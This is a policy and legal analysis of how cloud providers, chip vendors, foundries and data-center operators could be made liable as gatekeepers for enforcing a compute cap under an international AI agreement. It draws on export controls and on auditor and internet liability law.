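# Gatekeeper liability for cloud providers and chip vendors under AI agreements

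## The companies between an AI developer and its computing power

Gatekeeper liability is a legal technique for preventing misconduct by penalizing a third party, called a gatekeeper, that could have stopped it by refusing to provide a service or product the wrongdoer needed. Auditors and banks have long had duties of this kind. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparable duties for companies that supply compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI models.

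Such duties could also support an AI agreement, meaning one between states that limits or conditions the development or use of AI. No agreement that caps AI development appears to be in force as of December 2026, so the evidence has to come from neighboring fields: banking, auditing and US export controls on AI chips. Evidence about the supply chain itself comes from the chip trade and those controls.

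Suppose that an agreement caps any single training run at 10^25 arithmetic operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. A developer that wants to use three times that many needs accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need some 2,400 years, so finishing in 90 days takes about 9,600 chips running together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of large-scale use that this run would meet, namely thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Hardly any developer can assemble that many chips without help from several other companies.

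### From chip design to rented compute

The chain begins with a chip designer. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators for sale, Google and Amazon design their own and also buy Nvidia's, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. A designer knows who places its large orders and can decline to fill them. But it often sells to a server maker or distributor, and then it learns who the final user is only if it asks. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, on its "no sell" list, according to a US government statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed is now under criminal investigation over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Refusing to sell stops future shipments but does not recover chips already delivered.

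Most chip designers own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes the silicon, and other firms then package it with fast memory and test it. A foundry can judge from the design roughly how powerful the chip will be, but it rarely knows anything about the AI developer that will use it. Refusing to make a chip is also a blunt measure, because it ends a whole product line rather than one training run. US export rules already use foundries as gatekeepers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rules presume certain advanced chips from designers without approved or authorized status are controlled data-center chips, and that a rule of November 2026 narrowed how a foundry can rebut that presumption.

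Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro are next in the chain. They mount the accelerators on boards and add processors, networking and cooling. An order for 9,600 accelerators means 1,200 servers of eight chips each, plus the equipment to connect them. That equipment can indicate the buyer's purpose, because training one large model takes very fast links between machines, while a business that rents out chips a few at a time can manage with slower ones. The server maker can withhold the shipment and, later, spare parts and repairs. If the sale goes through a distributor, the distributor may be the only company in the chain that has dealt with the buyer directly. It has only a name, a delivery address and a payment to judge the buyer by, and a shell company can supply all three.

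A data-center operator runs the building, power and cooling for the servers, whether or not it owns the chips inside. With their servers and cooling, 9,600 H100s draw roughly 12 to 15 megawatts, so no operator could overlook them. The operator can refuse the space or cut the power, but it cannot see what the chips are computing.

Of these companies, a cloud provider, which rents out compute remotely, knows the most about what a developer is doing. Heim and colleagues found that providers have, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware is running. With this, a provider could probably distinguish a large training run from inference (the running of a finished model) and estimate how many operations the run has used, which is the quantity a compute cap limits. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not confirm what the customer trained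 on or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues were analyzing feasibility, and they listed classifying workloads reliably despite deliberate evasion among the problems still to solve. A provider's power to refuse service is more certain, because it can close an account in the middle of a run, while a chip seller has no such control over a chip it has sold.

### Renting, housing and owning

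How many of these companies keep any hold over the developer depends on how the developer obtains its compute.

An AI developer can rent computing power from a cloud provider. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute this way, on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. During the contract, the cloud provider owns the machines, meters their use and can switch them off.

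An AI developer can buy accelerators and house them in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation. The developer controls the machines and the software on them. The building's operator knows only about the floor space, electricity and network lines the developer uses, and the chip seller loses most of its leverage once the chips are delivered. A rule that covered only cloud providers would miss this case.

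An AI developer can also own the whole data center, leaving outside firms to supply only equipment and electricity. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of it runs on chips Google designed. When Google trains a model, it is therefore the developer, the cloud provider and the chip designer. Heim and colleagues argued that the rules should treat such internal supply like supply to a customer, so that a company cannot escape them by relabeling its own use. That would produce records, but it would not create a third party with its own reasons to refuse. For Google, the nearest independent company able to withhold something essential is the foundry or the memory maker.

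A developer may also rent from a cloud provider that is itself a tenant, in which case either the provider or its landlord could cut off the developer's computing power. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that 60% of the capacity of hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, is in data centers they built and own. Much of the rest is in other companies' buildings.

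The host state is the state with legal and physical power over a provider or its data centers. A provider with headquarters in one country and machines in another may have two host states. A host state can fine the provider, search the premises, or order the provider to shut down or keep operating.

### How concentrated each layer is

Cloud and data-center ownership is concentrated and becoming more so. According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's data do not cover every owner.

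The owners outside the top five still hold a large amount of compute in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (a unit that converts other chips into H100s), with about 16 million in operation. The owners outside the top five would then hold around 5 million, enough on paper for about 500 clusters of 9,600. Many of those chips are already in use, scattered in small lots, or owned by companies that would never rent to a stranger. Even so, if the duty applied only to the five largest owners, the developer in the example would have many other companies to try. The best-known independent AI labs don't account for most of the stock either. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents.

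Fewer companies operate upstream. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, fabricates nearly all the leading accelerators sold outside China, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they use. Nvidia dominates chip design, though Google's and Amazon's own chips have weakened its position. Server manufacturing and distribution have many more companies, so a buyer turned away by one reseller can go to another.

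China has a second, growing supply chain for AI chips. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators there, 44% fewer than a year earlier, for a 34% share of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. These figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). They count chips, not computing power, so they do not show how much of China's compute each company supplies, but nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks raised their shipments. Having few companies in a layer of the supply chain helps an AI agreement only if states that honor the agreement have power over those companies, and the US government has little power over Huawei.

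### Why an agreement would limit compute

An AI system is made from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and send anywhere at almost no cost, but compute is physical. Heim and colleagues give four properties that make it the easiest of the three to govern: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can exclude a user from it, anyone can count it, and few companies produce it. A cap on operations also does not affect small users, since almost nobody needs thousands of accelerators for months.

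States have another reason to want a limit that can be counted. A state that restrains its own developers while a rival continues may fall behind, so Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse limits unless they can check that others are keeping them. They also point out that proving a model took fewer than a given number of operations does not prove it is safe, so somebody has to show separately that the cap addresses the danger. A fixed cap also becomes less strict over time, because developers learn to get more out of each operation. The chips also need not be in one place. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs required chips at a single site, but the US rule of November 2026 already adds up the compute of linked data centers.

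The obvious party to punish for breaking a cap is the company or state that ran the forbidden training. That penalty works by deterrence, so it is weak against a developer that expects the model to be worth more than any fine, has no assets to pay with, or is in a country whose courts will not act. A penalty on the supplier works earlier, by making the run harder to start, and it falls on a company with much less to gain. Assuming for illustration that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 90-day run brings the cloud provider about $41 million in revenue and no share in the model's value. A fine too small to deter the developer could easily exceed that. The drawback is that suppliers must investigate customers who have done nothing wrong, and will turn some of them away. The two penalties can also be combined, as when a court punishes a fraudster and a regulator fines the fraudster's bank.

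### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) lists both among the results of a meeting without major breakthroughs. The dialogue's official purpose, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

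Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that they agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Because this limits the use of AI, it is the nearest thing the two countries have to an AI agreement. It does not address compute, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader understanding on AI safety, but beyond human involvement, Bessent mentioned only unspecified "other safeguards". The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

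Other agreements have other aims. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no compute limit. In July 2026 China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) announced a new international body, which might administer a limit in future. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks against risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). That accord does not restrain the nine governments' own developers.

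In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the G7 countries issued their Hiroshima principles, which are also voluntary. Both call for stronger security around advanced models but set no penalties for noncompliance.

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on those who develop and deploy AI. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set out to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The most far-reaching American rule on suppliers took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting compute in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

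According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips, less than a tenth of the cluster in the example. The rule applies only to certain customers, whatever they compute, so a developer from a friendly country could use 9,600 chips for training that a cap would forbid without triggering this rule.

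Congress may expand export controls. According to ABC News, the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend them to remote access, and senators have proposed tracking chips after sale and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Researchers' proposals come closer to what an AI agreement would need. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers keep records of large users, verify what they are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They say the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to wherever oversight is lightest.

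## What makes an intermediary a gatekeeper

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers cut off developers that break the rules. Legal scholars have long asked which intermediaries can do that kind of job well. They first developed gatekeeper theory for white-collar fraud, where a dishonest company needs a lawyer or an accountant to complete its scheme, and later extended it to websites, banks and oil companies. The works that developed the theory do not discuss AI chips, so applying it to compute means arguing by analogy from those fields.

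### Kraakman's four conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave gatekeeper liability its name. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when the law should penalize people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. He described a problem that ranges from accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud to employers who hire people without permission to work.

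For gatekeeper liability he proposed four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it. If an ordinary fine would work, there is no reason to burden anyone else.
2. Private incentives to stop the misconduct are missing or inadequate. Some intermediaries already screen their customers for business reasons, and a legal duty would add little.
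3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". An accountant's refusal achieves little if the client can hire another accountant the next day.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, who in compute are nearly all of the customers.

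An intermediary can meet some of these conditions and still be a poor gatekeeper. An electric utility, for example, could stop a training run, but it has no practical way to tell a forbidden run from a permitted one.

### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers by how they deal with the wrongdoer. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who look bad on some simple measure. A chaperone has a deep, continuing relationship with a client and uses it to monitor and influence what the client does. Lawyers and accountants can be chaperones because they come to know a client's business and their profession requires them to know the rules that apply to it.

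A chip seller resembles a bouncer because it decides at the time of sale, using facts such as the buyer's name, the destination and the size of the order. The fit is imperfect because large buyers come back for more chips, spare parts and support, which gives the seller further chances to refuse. But each of these is another decision about whether to supply the buyer, and between them the seller can't see how the chips are being used.

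A cloud provider has the continuing relationship that a chaperone needs and can act in the middle of a run, but it is more doubtful that it has a chaperone's understanding. Zittrain writes that to police defamation, the companies that ran online bulletin boards in the 1990s would have had to become familiar with a vast range of messages and judge whether each was true. A cloud provider would face much the same problem if it had to decide whether a customer's model was dangerous.

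A cap on operations requires less of the provider. It has to count operations, which its metering already comes close to doing, and stop service when the count reaches the cap. This is a bouncer's test applied continuously. If the AI agreement instead required safety testing before training could continue, the provider would have to understand the customer's work, and only a provider whose engineers work closely with the customer might be able to do that. So the chip seller is a bouncer under almost any agreement, while the cloud provider's role depends on what the agreement prohibits.

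### Whistleblowers, employers and enforcer-firms

Zittrain lists the whistleblower as another gatekeeper role, but other scholars treat whistleblowers as a separate category. Cunningham (2007) distinguishes the two in *Beyond Liability* by what the third party does with its knowledge. A gatekeeper withholds its support and keeps the matter confidential, whereas a whistleblower tells the authorities or the public. On this account, a gatekeeper always has a duty to monitor but not always a duty to report.

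The difference would matter a great deal under an AI agreement, because a developer whose account is quietly closed can approach another provider with a better cover story. If the first provider also has to report the refusal, a regulator can warn the second. One company can have both duties, to refuse and to report. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to report on management's assessment of a company's internal controls. Van Loo (2020) argues in *The New Gatekeepers* that this made auditors hybrids of gatekeeper and whistleblower.

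Gatekeeper liability developed from employers' liability for their employees, but there are good reasons to keep the two apart, even though Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, treats employers' liability as a form of gatekeeping. If a delivery driver carelessly injures someone on the job, the employer usually pays even if it supervised the driver well, because the accident is a cost of its own business. A gatekeeper is an outsider and pays because it did not refuse to cooperate. Laidlaw also observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct, which is harder to say of a company whose own staff commit it.

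A company can be a gatekeeper in some cases and not in others. An employer acts as a gatekeeper when it turns away an applicant without a work permit, but it also answers for the staff it hires. If Google violates an agreement by training a model in its own data centers, a penalty on Google falls on the violator, whichever division is named.

Van Loo describes a newer arrangement in which US regulators require large companies to police other companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made Facebook oversee the privacy practices of outside app developers. Other agencies have required American Express to monitor independent debt collectors, and BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms. These "enforcer-firms" must write inspection rights into their contracts and pressure or punish violators. Part of the appeal is that large companies can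 have more staff for this work than regulators do. The US consumer finance regulator had 416 people to examine Goldman Sachs, Citibank and many other large banks, while Goldman Sachs alone had about 950 compliance staff in 2016.

An enforcer-firm differs from an auditor in who depends on whom. A company pays its auditor and can replace one who causes trouble. An enforcer-firm is usually a customer of the business it polices, or a partner that business cannot easily lose, so losing it can devastate the business.

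Cloud providers share features of both groups. The developer pays the provider, as a company pays its auditor, but the provider also controls a scarce resource, which gives it some of an enforcer-firm's power. A start-up renting a few hundred chips needs its provider far more than the provider needs it. The provider may be the more dependent party when a customer accounts for a large share of its revenue, and a duty to refuse would then be hardest to carry out against the developers most able to break a cap.

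Van Loo thinks enforcer-firms are too new to judge conclusively, and warns that a badly designed system would give private companies a great deal of unaccountable power. The more one business controls another, the more readily a US court will hold it liable for what the other does. An AI agreement that required a cloud provider to inspect its customers' work closely might therefore unintentionally expose the provider to liability in private lawsuits.

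### The conditions applied to compute

Kraakman's first condition concerns the misconduct and its penalties, so the answer is the same for every supplier. The other three conditions depend on the supplier. The table gives a rough judgment for each layer, assuming the violation is a training run that exceeds a cap on operations.

| Supplier | Private reason to refuse | Power to stop the run | Cost of detecting it |
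|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry or memory maker | Weak | Strong over future chips, none over chips already sold | Low for judging a chip's power, very high for tracing its user |
| Chip designer | Weak without export law | Fair for large new orders, weak after resale | Moderate for direct buyers, high behind distributors |
| Server maker or distributor | Weak | Poor alone, because rivals are many | High, since a shell company can supply the paperwork |
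| Data-center operator | Weak | Fair, though the developer can move or split the cluster | Low for size, prohibitive for purpose |
| Cloud provider | Weak, and weaker if it has invested in the developer | Strong during a run, poor before one | Low for counting operations, high for judging content |

**Seriousness and direct penalties.** Zittrain separates acts that are wrong only because a law prohibits them, such as parking violations, from acts that are immoral in themselves. A run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations that exceeds a cap of 10^25 resembles a parking violation, because nothing dangerous happens at exactly 10^25. Exceeding the cap is serious only to the extent that the cap stands in for a real danger.

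If it does, prevention has an advantage over punishment. Someone who defrauds investors can sometimes pay them back, but a finished model is a file that people can copy, and a fine doesn't remove the copies. But a company with large assets in a state that enforces the agreement may obey for fear of ordinary penalties, especially if its executives could go to prison, and gatekeepers would then mostly add cost.

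**Private incentives.** Intermediaries sometimes police misconduct without a legal duty to do so. Van Loo gives the example of a bank that lends against land and inspects it for hazardous chemicals, because pollution would reduce the value of its collateral. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* argues that contracts alone often give certifiers, who vouch for products to buyers, enough reason to screen accurately.

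Little of this applies to compute. A lender that takes accelerators as collateral cares whether the chips exist and earn rent, and an oversized training run threatens neither. Reputation also matters less. Cunningham describes auditors and similar gatekeepers as pledging their reputations to investors, so a certificate from a disreputable auditor has little value. An accelerator performs the same calculations whoever sold it, so chips from a supplier that nobody trusts are just as useful to a violator.

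Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed is weak evidence that suppliers have a private incentive to police their customers, because US export controls had already made such sales legally risky. Some providers even have a reason to ignore violations. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each may share in the value of a customer's model as well as earning income from renting out compute. Of Kraakman's conditions, compute suppliers most clearly meet the one about missing private incentives.

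**Power to prevent.** A developer refused by one supplier can try another. Suppose a layer has 20 suppliers, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing the developer. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With three suppliers, it is 73%. If each of the 20 had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse would rise to 82%. Gatekeeping can therefore work despite some carelessness when a layer has few suppliers, but it requires almost perfect compliance when there are many.

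Layers combine more favorably, because the developer has to get through all of them. If each supplier is 90% reliable, a developer facing both the layer of 20 and the layer of three would fail about 76% of the time. These figures assume that suppliers act independently. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, criticizes earlier scholarship for assuming a single gatekeeper when in practice several depend on one another. Suppliers would do better than these figures if they shared warnings, and worse if each relied on somebody else's check.

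Foundries have the fewest substitutes, at least outside China, but their refusal to make chips cannot stop a run on chips already in operation. A cloud provider can stop a run within minutes, but a developer that it refuses before the run starts can look elsewhere. A provider fails this condition altogether if its host state can order it to keep serving a customer.

The law can also reduce the alternatives to using a gatekeeper. For most of American history, stock exchanges were not effective gatekeepers. Van Loo recounts that in the early 1900s the New York Stock Exchange handled only a fraction of trades even in New York, since most deals took place in brokers' offices, in coffee houses and on the street. Reforms gradually made the exchanges harder to avoid, though federal law did not require every broker to register until 1983. Cloud providers outside the five largest companies similarly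 give customers a way to avoid the main gatekeepers. A duty on every provider above a certain size would make gatekeeping more reliable than a stricter duty on only the biggest would.

**Cost of detection.** If an agreement caps operations, a cloud provider can do much of the checking with its invoices. An H100 running at its full 10^15 operations per second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 2.8 million chip-hours, to reach a cap of 10^25. At $2 an hour, the rent would be about $5.6 million. A provider could clear every customer who spent less without looking at any code. It would need to lower that cutoff to allow for newer chips and for training at lower numerical precision, which runs faster, but most customers would still spend far less.

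The invoice test fails if a developer divides the work among several providers and stays under the threshold at each. No single provider could detect this at reasonable cost, but a regulator that received reports from all of them could, which is another reason to combine refusal with reporting.

A badly written duty can also discourage the checking it is supposed to produce. Zittrain compares two defamation cases against early online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable because it was a passive distributor that could not have screened the material. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to a publisher's higher standard because it had tried to keep offensive posts off its service, though the court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. An AI agreement that penalized providers only for what they had seen would give them a similar reason to see less of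 their customers' work, for example by offering encrypted computing that hides it from them.

According to Zittrain, CompuServe's defense also had a factual flaw, because screening had been possible and the court was wrong to think otherwise. Courts and regulators depend on companies to tell them what a technical system can detect. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, which is about immigration enforcement, describes this as a "monitoring paradox," in which the skills that let a gatekeeper catch wrongdoing also help it evade its own duties. The article proposes having other private actors watch the gatekeeper. For a cloud provider, that might mean an outside auditor with access to its usage records.

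### Landlords, resellers and owners

A colocation landlord can make a crude estimate of a tenant's computation by measuring its electricity use. A 9,600-chip cluster like the one described earlier uses roughly 10 gigawatt-hours for every 10^25 operations. A tenant that uses far less than that on similar chips has probably not broken the cap. High electricity use does not show that a tenant has broken it, because a cryptocurrency mine or a company serving millions of chatbot users could draw just as much power. More efficient chips would also use less electricity for the same computation, and the landlord may not know which chips are in the racks.

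A data center landlord can therefore do little more than screen tenants. It can find out who a tenant is, ask what equipment is coming in, refuse a tenant that will not answer, and tell a regulator about large installations. Making it liable for every violation in the building would penalize it for violations it had no means of detecting. Cutting the power is also a drastic remedy if the tenant is a cloud provider, since hundreds of innocent customers could lose service along with the violator.

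When a developer rents cloud capacity through a reseller, neither the provider nor the reseller is a satisfactory gatekeeper alone. Suppose a reseller rents 20,000 accelerators from a large provider and sublets 9,600 of them to a single developer. The provider runs the machines and can switch them off, but it bills only the reseller, whose total use is always high, so the developer's use does not stand out. The reseller deals with the developer directly, but it may be a small company with poor records and little to lose.

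Van Loo's idea of the enforcer-firm fits resellers better than it fits ordinary cloud customers. A reseller has nothing to sell without the provider, so the provider can insist on knowing who the end users are, reserve a right to inspect, and end the contract if the reseller lies. But a right to inspect does little if the provider does not follow up, and Facebook's experience is a reason for caution. After the FTC's 2012 order, Facebook reported that it sent questionnaires to outside companies and audited their security when the answers or the data seemed to call for it. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica still got access to millions of users' data, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded to Congress in 2018 that the company had to do more to make sure developers protected user data.

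A developer that owns its data center has no cloud provider or landlord that could refuse it service. The electric utility is the obvious substitute gatekeeper, but it cannot tell one computation from another and often has a legal duty to provide service. Van Loo notes that American utilities must serve even unprofitable customers, so a duty to refuse service would have to override this older duty.

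Internet regulators faced a version of this problem when file sharing moved to peer-to-peer networks, which had no central website to shut down. The US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but Zittrain judged that the decision had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers and ask for programs that somebody could recall or modify after installation.

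The counterpart in compute is a chip that its designer can locate or disable after the sale, and US senators have already proposed tracking chips. Such a chip would give the designer some of the continuing control that a cloud provider has. It would also give whoever controlled the designer power over every honest owner. Zittrain reports a similar worry from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig that overeager regulation of technology would disrupt its legitimate uses. Without such chips, gatekeepers can reach a self-sufficient developer only when it buys new accelerators, replacement parts or more network equipment. A developer that already owns the 9,600 chips in the example could finish its 90-day run without buying any of these.

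## How much fault the law should require

A supplier can check a customer carefully and still be fooled. The states that write an AI agreement would have to decide whether the supplier is liable anyway or only if it was at fault. Most of the law and scholarship on this question is about auditors, exporters, gun makers and internet companies, so applying it to compute takes some guesswork.

Suppose a front company rents 9,600 H100s from a cloud provider for 90 days. It tells the provider that it will run a finished chatbot for paying users, a use that a cap on training does not restrict. The real owner is an AI developer, which uses the chips for a training run three times the permitted size. The front company is four months old, gives a law office as its address and has paid in advance. Nobody at the provider has looked at the usage records, which show thousands of chips working in step day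 and night, whereas a chatbot's load would rise and fall with its users.

### Four rules for the same illegal run

Under strict liability, the provider pays for an illegal run on its machines even if it took care to prevent one, so the regulator does not have to prove carelessness. A sensible provider would buy every check that costs less than the penalties it avoids, then raise its prices to cover the remaining penalties. It would also have a reason to keep quiet about a violation it discovered later, unless the law reduced the penalty for companies that report.

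Under a negligence rule, the provider pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges often test this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. A judge would probably fault this provider for not checking who was behind a new company with a law office as its address, or for not checking its own records. In closer cases, the judge would need an estimate of the harm done by an oversized model, and nobody has a reliable one.

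If the law requires knowledge in the everyday sense, the provider in the example pays nothing. Its best policy is to ask few questions and avoid reading the usage records.

The law can also set a fixed procedure. It might require providers to identify the beneficial owner (the person or body that ultimately owns or controls the customer), record the purpose of the rental and compare usage with that purpose every month. A provider would be liable for skipping a step even if the customer is honest, but not for being deceived after completing every step. Providers would probably do little beyond the list, and violators would study it. But a regulator can inspect the paperwork before anyone has broken the cap, and inspectors from two rival states can use the same list without agreeing on what "reasonable" means.

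A hypothetical example shows how the incentives differ. Suppose one in a hundred large customers is a violator and the fine is $400 million, about ten times the $41 million in rent from the run. Checking ownership and usage records costs $50,000 per customer and catches four in five violators. The check cuts the provider's expected fine per customer from $4 million (1% of $400 million) to $800,000 (0.2%).

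| Rule | Expected cost per customer if the provider skips the check | Expected cost per customer if it makes the check | Who bears a violation that the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $4 million | $850,000 | The provider, then its customers through higher prices |
| Negligence | $4 million | $50,000 | The public |
| Knowledge | Nothing | $50,000 | The public |
| Fixed procedure | A fine for the missed step, violation or not | $50,000 | The public |

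The table leaves out the rent a provider loses by refusing violators and assumes that the regulator discovers every violation. If the regulator discovered only one in four, the fine would have to be four times as large to have the same effect.

Strict liability and negligence both make the check worthwhile. The provider bears the remaining $800,000 of risk under strict liability, while the public bears it under negligence. Strict liability may be less fair than it sounds, because the provider will try to pass the cost on to its customers, most of whom are honest.

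### Higher prices and honest customers

In *Gatekeeper Liability*, the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani (2003) analyzed what happens when wider liability makes gatekeepers charge more. Higher prices won't necessarily deter wrongdoers, because a wrongdoer may value the service more than an honest customer does. In that case, Hamdani warned, liability "may drive out only law-abiding clients".

In the example, a provider that cannot tell its customers apart would add $4 million, or almost 10%, to every large contract. A drug company with a fixed research budget might give up its project, but a developer that expects billions from an illegal model would pay. If the provider began with 200 large customers, two of them violators, and 50 of the honest ones departed, the expected fine per remaining customer would rise to $5.3 million. That would drive out more honest customers.

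Hamdani did not conclude that gatekeepers should escape liability, because liability also gives them a reason to monitor clients and stop misconduct. The case for it depends on how well they can do so. With the $50,000 check, the surcharge in the example falls from $4 million to $850,000, about 2% of the rent. So a cloud provider that can count operations cheaply is a reasonable candidate for strict liability, but a data-center landlord that sees only an electricity bill is a poor one, because its liability would act mainly as a tax on tenants.

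The best-known argument for strict liability comes from securities law, where accountants and underwriters can often defend themselves by showing that they investigated with due diligence. Frank Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) proposed abolishing that defense for misstatements in the documents that companies publish when they sell securities. To limit each gatekeeper's liability, the proposal let it choose in advance what percentage of its client's liability to bear, above a minimum set by Congress.

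Partnoy's *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (2004) gives several reasons for strict liability. It makes gatekeepers prevent misconduct without an expensive inquiry into inexact standards of care. Reputation alone is not enough, since a gatekeeper may rationally sacrifice its reputation when the profit is large enough. A gatekeeper may also still have money after a fraud comes to light and the client has collapsed. This last reason applies to the case of the front company, which would probably have no assets left by the time a regulator arrived.

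Partnoy was replying to John Coffee, another law professor, who also favored strict liability for auditors but wanted a different limit. Coffee would cap a gatekeeper's liability at a multiple, for example ten times, of the most it had earned from the client in any recent year. The provider in the example would then owe at most about $410 million, however large the harm. Under Partnoy's rule, if the developer owed $5 billion and the minimum share were 5%, the provider would owe at least $250 million.

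Coffee's cap is easier to calculate and insure against than Partnoy's percentage. But a developer that spread its training run evenly over three providers would reduce each provider's maximum liability to about $137 million. Liability under Partnoy's percentage depends on the size of the violation, so calculating it requires a figure for what the developer owes. An AI agreement could set that figure through a schedule of fines that rise with the number of operations over the agreement's limit.

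Letting gatekeepers choose what percentage of liability they bear would work badly for compute. Partnoy expected investors to treat a high percentage as a sign that the gatekeeper had confidence in its client. Coffee doubted that a handful of large audit firms would compete by offering higher percentages, and thought managers might prefer a gatekeeper with little at stake. In the compute market, no investors rely on the provider's word about the customer's training runs, so provider and developer would both choose the minimum. The states would therefore have to set the percentage.

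### Knowledge under US export controls

US export controls show how a knowledge standard can close its most obvious loophole, deliberate ignorance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 231.106 Knowingly* uses almost the same definition in the rules for CHIPS Act funding, the US subsidy program for chipmaking.

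The export-control definition of knowledge covers deliberate blindness but not negligence. If a sales manager at the cloud provider suspected that the chatbot story was false and told colleagues not to open the usage records, the manager would have knowledge under the definition. Staff who had never thought about the customer would probably lack it, however careless they had been.

In 2004 the Bureau proposed a standard closer to negligence. The proposal would have added a "reasonable person" standard, replaced the words "high probability", and given exporters that took specified steps a safe harbor, or protection from liability. It never took effect. A seller can still answer, as Nvidia has, that it did not believe a buyer was diverting chips, although official lists of red flags (warning signs that oblige a seller to inquire) can make that answer harder to defend.

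Most civil penalties do not require knowledge. A company that ships a controlled chip without a required license is liable even if the cause was a clerk's honest mistake. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which broadly means knowing the conduct was unlawful.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a maximum criminal fine of $1 million per violation, plus up to 20 years in prison for an individual. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 (adjusted for inflation in January 2025), whichever is greater. The Bureau can also bar a company from exporting, which could hurt a chip seller more than any fine.

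For large sales, the civil maximum is much higher than the Act's criminal fine. At $30,000 each, 9,600 accelerators cost $288 million, so a single illegal sale of that size could bring a civil penalty of $576 million. A general sentencing law lets courts raise criminal fines to twice the gain or loss, but criminal law mainly adds the possibility of prison. A sales manager working for a bonus may fear prison far more than a fine the employer pays.

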